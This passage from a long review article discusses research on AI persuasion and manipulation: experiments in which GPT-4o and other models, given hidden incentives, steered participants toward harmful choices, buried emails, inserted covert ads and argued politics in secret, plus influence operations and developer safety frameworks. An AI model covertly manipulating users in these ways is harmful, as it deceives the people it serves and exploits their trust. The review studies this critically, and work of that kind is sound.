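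Manipulation may still have some effect. The team measured four outcomes in each of three domains, and the tactics version did at least slightly better than the goal-only version on all 12. Three of these differences were statistically significant, covering both belief measures in health and belief strengthening in finance, but the team counted tactics only in the third domain. The instructions also differed in that only the goal-only version was told not to invent facts. Invented facts could have helped the tactics version without appearing in the count, because the list of eight tactics has no general category for false statements.

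Comparing individual policy conversations gives more detailed but less reliable results. Appeals to fear and guilt tended to occur in conversations where people's beliefs changed less, while maligning and sowing doubt about institutions were more common where beliefs changed. If some tactics help and others backfire, the total number of tactics used will predict little about belief change. Akbulut and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, and they had to revise these results after finding an error in their data.

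The correlations also don't establish causation. A model may appeal to guilt because the target keeps resisting, in which case guilt would accompany failure without causing it. The topic could also distort the correlations. It is easier to malign someone in an argument about tax breaks for private schools than in one about railways, and if people are also easier to persuade about schools, maligning will look more effective than it is.

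The simplest reason is probably that both versions also used ordinary arguments. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, a model lost about two-thirds of its effect when it could not use evidence and reasoning. If facts account for most of the effect, adding a few threats or reproaches to a conversation full of facts won't change the result much.

### Steering people towards a bad choice

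*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used problems with one good option and three harmful ones, unlike the policy questions in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, where neither side was wrong. A participant choosing a fitness tracker, for example, could pick a suitable one, one that was probably a scam, one that was over budget, or a cheap one with a costly subscription. Other participants considered an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend, where the good option was to deal with it constructively and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

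The 233 participants each discussed three such problems with GPT-4o. A neutral version tried to help them. A second version had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user favoured a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden scoring | Hidden scoring and strategies |
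|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These effects are large, even allowing for small groups of about 40 people, but their exact size is less certain. The paper's abstract gives the neutral version's first figure as 35.8%, and a later version of the paper restates the results as odds ratios of roughly 5 to 8. In the table, shifts to a harmful option are about twice as common with a manipulative model in finance and about three times as common in the emotional problems. The other columns could mislead without the neutral one, because more than a quarter of financial decisions got worse after a conversation with a model that was trying to help.

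The list of strategies made no detectable difference to people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a model needs only a hidden objective, and no special expertise, to manipulate people. That goes a little too far, because even the version without the list was told to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses before choosing a strategy. The result shows that GPT-4o didn't need a list of textbook techniques once it was told to look for weaknesses. All three versions had the participants' personality scores, so the experiment can't show whether that information helped.

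The third version, which could choose tactics from the list, used pleasure induction, which plays on positive feelings, in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. It tried to make people feel guilty in only 5% and 2%, respectively. Charm and flattery aren't among the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted, so their method would miss much of what this model did. A low rate on one list of tactics may mean only that the model manipulates in ways the list leaves out.

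Most participants didn't seem to notice the manipulation. In the financial problems, 87% of those who talked with the second version and 79% of those who talked with the third described it as helpful. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, but 13% and 29% respectively mentioned signs of them anyway. The strategies may have made the model's motives easier to notice without making it more effective, although the difference is only about six people. In the emotional problems, fewer than one in ten participants mentioned anything suspicious.

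### Hidden incentives in ordinary advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 participants each chose a question that people might really ask a chatbot about careers, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. For some participants, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, encouraging overwork, extracting personal data or promoting sponsored products. For others, it had a matching benign incentive, such as encouraging the user to seek support from friends. A control group talked with a model that had no hidden incentive.

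With a harmful incentive, the model moved beliefs in the intended direction by 9.7 points without information about the user and 10.4 points with a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances. With a benign incentive, the shifts were −2.8 points without the profile and −0.4 points with it, neither distinguishable from zero. The average shift in the control groups was 1.4 points.

Shen and colleagues suggest that people shifted less toward the benign positions because they already agreed with many of them, so the result doesn't prove that models are better at harming people than helping them. It is also unclear how much harm a ten-point shift represents. One of the statements was "AI can provide emotional support", and someone who comes to agree with it a little more hasn't necessarily been harmed.

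The profile added 0.7 points to the effect of a harmful incentive. By a rough calculation, the confidence interval runs from about −4 to 5 points, so the result is consistent with the very small benefits of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, but also with considerably larger ones.

The team repeated the experiment with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash and reports almost the same average change, 15.8 points compared with 15.7. But this figure counts changes in either direction, including those of people who moved away from the model's goal or placed the slider carelessly, so two models could have the same average even if only one were good at manipulation.

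Shen and colleagues also checked whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify which conversations had changed people's beliefs. Eight of nine measures, including ones for deception, unethical strategies and mental manipulation, had almost no correlation with the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. GPT-4o did much better when given the transcript and asked to predict the person's final rating. Its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones, and adding the person's profile didn't help.

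This supports Akbulut and colleagues' finding that tactics are a poor guide to results. It also casts doubt on using models to count tactics. On a five-point scale for how strongly the chatbot pursued its hidden incentive, human annotators gave the manipulative versions an average of 4.5, while a language model gave them 2.2. The annotators rated only 17 conversations, but if the gap is real, automated counts may miss a lot of subtle steering.

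### Advertisements inside the answers

A company can profit from a user's trust without using threats or invented facts. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot built on OpenAI models inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from their messages, chose a product related to the conversation, and worked it into the reply. A user planning a holiday might get a detailed itinerary for the country whose tourist board had paid. Adding advertisements lowered the chatbot's scores on some standard ability tests by only about 2%.

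The researchers had 179 people use the chatbot for everyday tasks, with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Tang notes in *Ads that Talk Back*, a set of slides about the study, that the users didn't know beforehand that the chatbot carried advertising. Even when the advertisements were labelled, 49% of users noticed none, and very few clicked on the label. Several who wanted to know more asked the chatbot.

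Tang and colleagues report that participants found chatbot replies with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than ordinary ones. When the researchers told them about the hidden advertising, many called it manipulative and intrusive.

The experiment is good evidence that people fail to notice covert advertising, but weak evidence that it works. Fast Company Middle East reports that many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions, and that some had "outsourced" those decisions to it completely. But the researchers measured people's impressions and didn't record whether anyone bought a product. Every advertisement was personalised, so the experiment can't show whether the profiles made a difference.

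### A model's record on one task

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested whether some models are more manipulative than others regardless of the task. If so, a developer could measure this once and apply the result everywhere. The study put six leading models through 13,590 simulated scenarios. The models bargained over tokens, argued for false claims in front of a jury, contributed to a common fund, sold products with known defects, and rated candidates while secretly favouring one of them. All the other participants were models or scripts.

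The researchers ranked the six models on each task by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it, then compared the rankings for each pair of tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Four of the ten pairs had negative correlations. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least as a seller.

The main cause of manipulation also varied by setting. It was the penalty for exaggerating in bargaining, the wording of the instructions in the common fund, and the quality of the product in selling. A model can sell a good product honestly, so testing it only with good products would reveal little about how it would sell a defective one.

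The researchers later added a sixth task to test their conclusions. The model had to sort a user's emails while following a hidden instruction to bury messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints. Anthropic's Claude almost never buried them. When their instructions permitted manipulation, four of the other five models mishandled those messages over 25 percentage points more often than the user's other emails. But Claude was in the middle of the group in the debate, sales and committee tasks, so someone who had seen only the email results might have trusted it too much in sales.

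The average of 0.055 is imprecise, because a correlation based on six models is very rough. The scores also measure different things. Zaman and colleagues measured propensity in sales, by counting misleading answers, but efficacy in the debate, by measuring whether the jury's beliefs moved. The two most strongly negative correlations, −0.60 and −0.54, both involve the debate, so they may partly reflect the difference between how willing a model is to mislead and how good it is at misleading. Even so, it still makes sense to test a model as a salesperson to find out how it will behave in that role. Akbulut and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the differences between their policy, finance and health results.

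### The missing human manipulators

None of these experiments compares a manipulative model with a manipulative person. For comparison, Akbulut and colleagues used cards, Sabour and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used better-behaved models, and Tang and colleagues used a chatbot without advertisements. Zaman and colleagues compared models with one another. The results show that a model with bad instructions can mislead people, but not whether it does so more effectively than a manipulative person would.

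Some experiments do include human deceivers, with mixed results. In the quiz experiment with paid human persuaders, Claude was better than people at getting quiz takers to accept wrong answers, but the persuaders were ordinary survey-site users and the questions were trivia. In Czybik and colleagues' phishing trial, the human expert got more than twice as many clicks as the small models. The AI accounts on Reddit beat human users with the help of invented identities, but most of those users were presumably telling the truth, so the result doesn't show how AI compares with human manipulators.

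The evidence that models are better than people is much stronger for persuasion in general than for manipulation. Models have beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers at making a case in text, but no experiment described here compares them with experienced con artists or high-pressure salespeople under the same rules.

It is hard to guess whether a model or a person would manipulate better. False claims persuade about as well as true ones, and a model can produce them much faster than a person, which suggests that its advantage in debate would carry over to manipulation. But a good con artist may depend less on the number of claims than on choosing the right victim, waiting for a moment of weakness and building trust over weeks, none of which can be tested in a ten-turn chat about a fitness tracker.

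A fairer test would be relatively easy to design. Researchers could repeat Sabour and colleagues' experiment with human salespeople in place of GPT-4o, give them the same information about each participant, and pay them a commission when someone chooses the harmful option. The paid persuaders in the trivia quiz were already willing to mislead strangers for a bonus.

### What researchers can't ethically test

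Such a test is harder to justify than to design, because researchers may not cause serious harm to find out how well manipulation works. They therefore use imaginary stakes or avoid sensitive subjects. Akbulut and colleagues made participants watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz afterwards to make sure they understood that the funds and supplements weren't real. Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm. Sabour and colleagues' participants played a character with a problem and spent no money of their own.

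These precautions could bias the results in either direction. People may follow bad advice more readily when nothing is at stake, which would make manipulation look too effective. But Sabour and colleagues also excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition, and a real manipulator might target those people, so the results could also understate the effect. Participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful financial option, which is weak evidence that the exclusion matters. Google DeepMind (2026) warns in its summary of Akbulut and colleagues' work that laboratory behaviour doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

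The limits also apply to the model's instructions. Akbulut and colleagues note that they could make Gemini act more adversarially towards simulated participants than would have been acceptable with real ones. Researchers are therefore least able to test the most aggressive manipulation on people, and simulated people are a poor substitute.

Publishing these experiments in detail can also help people build more manipulative systems. Sabour and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they published the prompts that made GPT-4o manipulative, but argued that other scientists needed the prompts to check the work and that the main danger comes from giving a model a hidden objective, not from elaborate instructions.

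## How long the effects last and whether they reach people outside experiments

Most persuasion experiments measure people's views within minutes of a message or conversation. An effect that lasts minutes may be enough for a fraudster, but a campaign that talks to voters in September wants them to still be persuaded in November. It also has to find voters willing to talk to it.

### Follow-ups after one to ten months

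In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had taken part in their contests between models and humans. Of the roughly 4,050 who had discussed British policy, 2,782 rated the same statements again, a median of ten months after their conversations.

The models originally moved these people by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could be due to chance (−1.1 to 1.9). The models' lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

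On these figures, the models kept 14% of their effect and the humans 5%, but the intervals are too wide to show that AI persuasion lasts longer. Either group could have kept about a quarter of its effect or almost none. The researchers found no sign that the models' effect faded faster, though they had a reason to expect it. People who change their minds without much thought tend to change back sooner, and a 300-word reply that arrives instantly leaves little time for thought.

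Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that an effect that lasts for months can't come from people who were inattentive or who told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained. But the 11 points that disappeared could have included some politeness, which would mean the initial persuasion was smaller than measured. The team did not preregister the follow-up, although it reused the analysis it had preregistered for the original experiments.

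Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave to Save the Children. The charity had already received the first donations, so this result matters mainly to anyone hoping that a single conversation will lead to regular giving.

Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author on studies in Britain and the United States, told AFP that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. If Rand meant the same British experiment, "half" is higher than the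 measured 36% to 42%.

Together, these results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it shrank by 60% every month, about 1% would remain after five months and 0.01% after ten. Even the lower end of the estimate for the 2026 models, about 3%, is well above that. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and issues.

Conspiracy beliefs may return more slowly than political views. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. One possible reason is that someone who learns why the flag on the moon seemed to wave loses a reason to think the landing was faked and won't easily regain it, while anyone who follows British politics keeps hearing the other side's case.

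Some effects might also spread to other beliefs, which a follow-up about the original belief would not measure. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes later experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy theories about two events that had just happened: the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. It reports that a single conversation might also make people less receptive to conspiracy theories about future events.

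A persuader could offset the fading by talking to the same person again. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The total right after a conversation would then level off at 12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points, less than twice the effect of a single conversation. This estimate is probably too high, because the model would run out of new arguments and the target would have less room to move.

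### Voters in three elections

Many people are unfamiliar with policy questions such as rail ownership, but most voters already have a view of the candidates. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on candidates in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 people in the American experiment rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and explained their preferences. They then spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot that had been given these explanations and argued for one of the candidates. All of them knew they were talking to an AI.

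According to Smithsonian Magazine, a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by up to ten points. The effect was probably smaller in the US because voters there had already heard so much about both candidates.

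Rand told AFP that about one in 25 Americans and about one in ten Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote. Rand also pointed out that stated intentions aren't votes. If a third of the American effect remained after a month, Trump supporters would still have been a little over one point closer to Harris.

That effect is small, but so is the effect of ordinary campaigning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which campaign advertisements changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect that could be due to chance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models directly with advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive, with Claude models doing best and Grok worst. Both comparisons assume that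 the voter is already paying attention, and it is much easier to get a voter's attention for a 30-second advertisement during a television programme than for a conversation.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A company with a popular chatbot could slip political arguments into everyday chats. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people in three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

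Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers translate these effects into 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. The ratio between the two effects is about twice as large in percentage points as in standard deviations, probably in part because the smaller effect was rounded to a whole point.

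The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow this, but probably not enough to rule out chance. Even with this margin, the true covert effect is very unlikely to be close to that of the open conversation.

The open conversation had an advantage because it came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. But if 40% of that effect lasted a month, about 8 of the 21 points would remain, still far more than the covert chatbot's effect.

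Covert persuasion may have failed because people seldom talked about the policy, in which case a chatbot could raise the subject itself. It may also have failed because an argument has to be brief and mild to stay hidden. Raising the subject more often would then help less, and it would make users suspicious.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their study is the best evidence so far against the fear that a chatbot could gradually change its users' politics without their noticing. However, it covers one economic policy over two months, and some people use the same chatbot for years and ask it directly whom to vote for.

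*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports that models clearly influenced people when told to argue for a side. When the same models answered in their usual way, with a political leaning but no instructions to persuade, any effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

### Personalised advertisements on Meta's platforms

Unlike chatbot companies, advertisers have to reach people who mostly scroll past what they post. Personalisation might help them if it is most useful before a conversation starts. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a 2026 conference paper, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had three models write advertisements for Guardian articles and ran some of them on Meta's platforms in Britain.

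They targeted women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. Each group saw an image with no text, a general advertisement, or one of three personalised versions. The first personalised version imitated how the group supposedly talked. The second used themes the group supposedly cared about, such as nostalgia for older readers. The third highlighted details from the article chosen to suit the group. For a hiking article, it might stress endurance for men and scenery for women.

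None of this significantly increased the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on the advertisement, and some versions did worse than the general one with some groups. Surveys predicted engagement poorly. Older people asked what would appeal to others their age favoured the one kind of advertisement that significantly reduced engagement among older users.

The test was small. All the advertisements came from one article, and each ran for three days on a budget of €20 a day. Meta's testing tool also doesn't run a fair experiment, because its software keeps choosing which users in each group see an advertisement. Liking a post about a hike is very different from changing one's mind.

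The personalisation was also crude. It relied on traits such as being a woman or over 55, which reveal far less about someone than their own posts do. Phishing emails personalised using web searches about each target probably did get more clicks than generic ones. The test does show that a model's guess about what "young adults" like may not help at all with a real audience.

Personalised text did affect who saw the advertisements. Without any targeting instructions, it shifted delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%, because Meta's software uses the text to predict who will be interested. An advertiser may therefore gain more from the text's effect on delivery than from its effect on readers.

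### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, and then they have to accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance. For a campaign, the average result across everyone it contacts is roughly

average shift = share who complete a conversation × effect on those people

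Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1% of them, or 10,000, complete a conversation as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments. The table gives the average shift, in points on a 100-point scale, for this campaign and some alternatives.

| Scenario | Complete a conversation | Effect on them | Average across everyone contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, straight afterwards | 1% | 12.9 | 0.13 |
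| Model, five to ten months later | 1% | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| Elite debaters, straight afterwards | 1% | 8.3 | 0.08 |
| Model with twice the response | 2% | 12.9 | 0.26 |

Replacing champion debaters with a model adds about 0.05 points, less than the 0.13 points gained by persuading one more person in a hundred to have the conversation. The model's main advantage for a campaign is that it can hold 10,000 conversations at once, while 56 debaters would need about a week of full-time work to hold that many.

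If one in 25 of those 10,000 people changed their intended vote, as in the American election experiment, the campaign would gain 400 votes, of which perhaps 130 would last a month. Each switch from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the campaign could overturn a lead of a little under 260 votes among a million people contacted. Even this result assumes that the people who reply are as open to persuasion as paid participants, when many may already support the candidate.

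The same calculation makes Velez and colleagues' result look less reassuring. If a campaign got 1% of people into the open conversation, the average shift across everyone would be 0.0036 standard deviations. The covert chatbot's average shift across everyone given it was 0.034, more than nine times as large. Open persuasion would have the larger average effect only if more than 9% of people took part. If the small covert effect is real, a company with a hundred million users could change more minds covertly than a texting campaign could by arguing openly.

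It may also become harder for automated persuaders to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to add more identity checks as AI improves, which would keep some of them out. They are less hopeful that people will dismiss what an AI tells them, because researchers haven't found that labelling messages as AI-written makes the messages less persuasive.

### Campaigns that text voters

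The assumption that 1% will talk is close to what American campaigns report. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the 1.7% reply rate that Tadepalli cites comes from Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign sent 23,000 texts. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, had more than 35,000 conversations from over three million texts, or about 1.2%.

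Those figures include everyone who wrote back, some of whom may have sent only a line or two. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, which sells the service, estimates that 10% to 20% of them stay for an hour or more. An hour of occasional texting may also contain less conversation than the 14 minutes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

The chatbots are also more restrained than the ones in the experiments. One supplier, Convos.ai, limits its chatbot to material the campaign provides. Vector has a second bot check each answer for mistakes before it goes out, and trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, one of the weaker strategies in the 2025 experiments. These chatbots probably make fewer claims than a model told to use as many facts as it can, so they may be less persuasive.

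Campaigns may not mind, because they also use the conversations to learn about voters. Convos.ai scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to volunteer). Parsi's campaign received every transcript, and Parsi phoned many of the people who disagreed most. Santalucia describes a woman who, after more than half an hour, told the chatbot about her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone else. The story is good evidence that some voters will confide in a campaign's chatbot, but it isn't evidence that any of them voted differently.

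Spending is also a weak measure of influence. Campaigns spent only about $50,000 on AI-generated advertisements in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The jump to $187 million in 2026 suggests that campaigns thought the advertisements worked, or at least found them cheap to make. Researchers and strategists thought some of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe and may have struck voters as manipulative.

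### Influence operations

Covert foreign campaigns have become better at spreading. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use AI for propaganda* reported that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, rose above Category 2. In October 2026, OpenAI put a Russian operation in Category 5 and an Iranian one in Category 4, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. Tadepalli's argument that such operations are hopeless relied on the 2024 ratings and was therefore out of date.

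The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America. Its local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one of the events. The story reached Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from the country.

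This is evidence of real influence, but AI seems to have had little to do with it. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and that AI-generated propaganda made up a minority of their work. An impostor could have fooled the schools with a convincing letterhead and no language model. The Category 5 rating measures how far the story spread and doesn't show that anyone in Peru or Poland changed their mind about Ukraine.

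The Iranian operation used AI for more of the persuading. The operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The pitches worked on editors, but nobody has measured the articles' effect on readers. The same operators also produced social media comments, which drew little response, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

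Both operations did best when they borrowed the credibility of an established outlet. Another Russian group, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), had promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Such tactics depend on getting a journalist or politician to repeat the message, after which the audience doesn't know where it came from. They have little in common with the persuasion experiments, where a model changes people's minds in conversation.

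Other OpenAI reports mainly show that influence operators use AI. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes four covert influence cases and stresses that operators combine AI with older tools. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Their operators also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically. Such automation lets a small team post much more, but it doesn't guarantee an audience. CNA reports that three groups of China-linked accounts active before the midterms drew attention mostly from within their own circles.

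### Whether anyone would notice success

The operations that worked may be the ones nobody has found. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some interference in the midterms may have gone unnoticed, and that people who were targeted have a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI can see only what happens on its own systems. The Russian operators gave themselves away partly by having ChatGPT write their internal reports. A more careful group would run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

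Members of the Reddit forum learned of the Zurich experiment only when the researchers told them, so covert AI persuasion has gone unnoticed before. Readers elsewhere are unlikely to be better at spotting AI accounts, because the forum had experienced moderators and members who enjoyed picking arguments apart.

The operators' own reports, however, suggest that their campaigns had few real successes, since operators with plenty of them wouldn't have needed to claim false ones or inflate their results. People who run influence campaigns want to impress whoever pays them, so their private accounts are more likely to exaggerate success than understate it. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. According to Business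 Today, internal reports also used misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' results.

The lack of visible effects is good evidence that AI persuasion has not changed millions of minds, but it is almost no evidence about smaller or more selective uses. If AI had moved a national electorate by five points, polls and results would probably have shown it. They couldn't show a shift of 0.13 points, since polls often miss by several points for other reasons. Election results also wouldn't reveal a scam or a campaign aimed at a few officials.

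A campaign could settle part of the question by texting a random half of its voters and later surveying both halves, but this experiment would be very hard to run. If ratings vary between people by about 30 points, as is typical on a 100-point scale, the campaign would need more than 800,000 survey answers from each half to have a good chance of detecting an average shift of 0.13 points.

It would be far easier to wait until people reply and then randomly give them either a persuasive conversation or one about something else. If the true effect among those who reply is 12.9 points, a study could detect it with about 85 people in each group. A few thousand would be enough to follow the effect until polling day, and Vector's chatbot has already had 35,000 conversations.

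## What safeguards and laws cover, and what they miss

Successful manipulation may never be detected, so a lot depends on what developers check before releasing a model and on what the law forbids. The leading developers disagree on whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks they test for. European law bans some AI manipulation, but a regulator has to prove several things that are hard to establish about a conversation.

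### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks that September. The company said at the time that it had built new tests involving human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The framework calls the threshold exploratory and does not quantify "substantially" or "severe".

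In practice, Google relies on alert thresholds, which a model should trigger before it reaches the real threshold. When a model triggers one, Google's staff and outside experts work out how close it is to the real one. A model that reaches the real threshold needs safeguards, a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and approval from an internal governance body before Google releases it to the public. Google also recommends protecting such a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could remove its safeguards. It doesn't recommend the strictest security because it argues that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

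When deciding whether a risk is acceptable under the framework, Google may consider whether other public models with weaker safeguards already have the same capabilities. This makes sense for one developer, since holding back a model protects nobody if a rival's model can do the same things. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one determines how much risk the others accept.

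The April version added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe, and applied it to weapons and to models that might escape human control, but not to manipulation. A model that helped thousands of small-time fraudsters might therefore never reach the only threshold set for manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assessed the model used in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. It found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than material made without AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models, and the model triggered no alert. The assessment was based only on outcome harms. Akbulut and colleagues did not publish figures on how often the model used manipulative tactics until their 2026 paper.

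A finding that a model is "not significantly better than earlier models" is weak reassurance. With about 600 people in each group, as in the finance experiment, the margin of error on a difference between two shares near 50% is about 5.6 percentage points. If each new model gained three points on the last, a test of that size would usually find no significant improvement, yet five releases would add 15 points. Google also compares every model with the same fixed baseline, which is more informative because it avoids this problem.

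Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, including tests by outside groups, but its chapter on misuse safeguards lists tests only for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This fits Google's framework, which requires safeguards once a model nears a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's summary of the thresholds it can't rule out the model approaching, which cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to get around human oversight, but not manipulation.

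thezvi also notices that such verdicts increasingly come from a company weighing many tests together and deciding how the whole looks. That works if the company takes the rules seriously and "utterly fails" if it doesn't. Manipulation is especially exposed to this problem, because the threshold has so little in it that an outsider could check.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

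The revised framework reserves its tracked categories for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion fits these criteria badly, because making a million people slightly more hostile to a policy isn't a sudden disaster, and most measured effects fade within months. That is a fair reason to treat persuasion differently from bioweapons, but it doesn't justify measuring persuasion less, since misuse investigations find campaigns only after they start.

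Without a persuasion threshold, outsiders also lose a way to check the company's reasoning. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi uses the persuasion section of OpenAI's GPT-4o system card as a case study and argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a task to its result, then to the threshold, the safeguards and the final judgement of risk.

Anthropic has never made a commitment like Google's. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy recognised highly persuasive AI as a potential risk but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in the company's commitments. Anthropic has since put more weight on how its models behave. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, not by exploiting their weaknesses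 or biases. This rule addresses process harm, which Google's threshold leaves out. It doesn't limit how persuasive Claude may be by legitimate means, and Claude won most of the contests in which models beat people.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among three dual-use capabilities it assesses, next to cybersecurity and weapons. Grok 4.20 was also one of the models that out-persuaded the professionals.

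A capability threshold covers what a model could do if someone misused it, while a constitution or Model Spec covers how the model will behave when nobody interferes. A company needs both, because someone who wants to manipulate people can still take control of a well-behaved model.

### What EU law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, contains two bans relevant to manipulation. A company that breaks either one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

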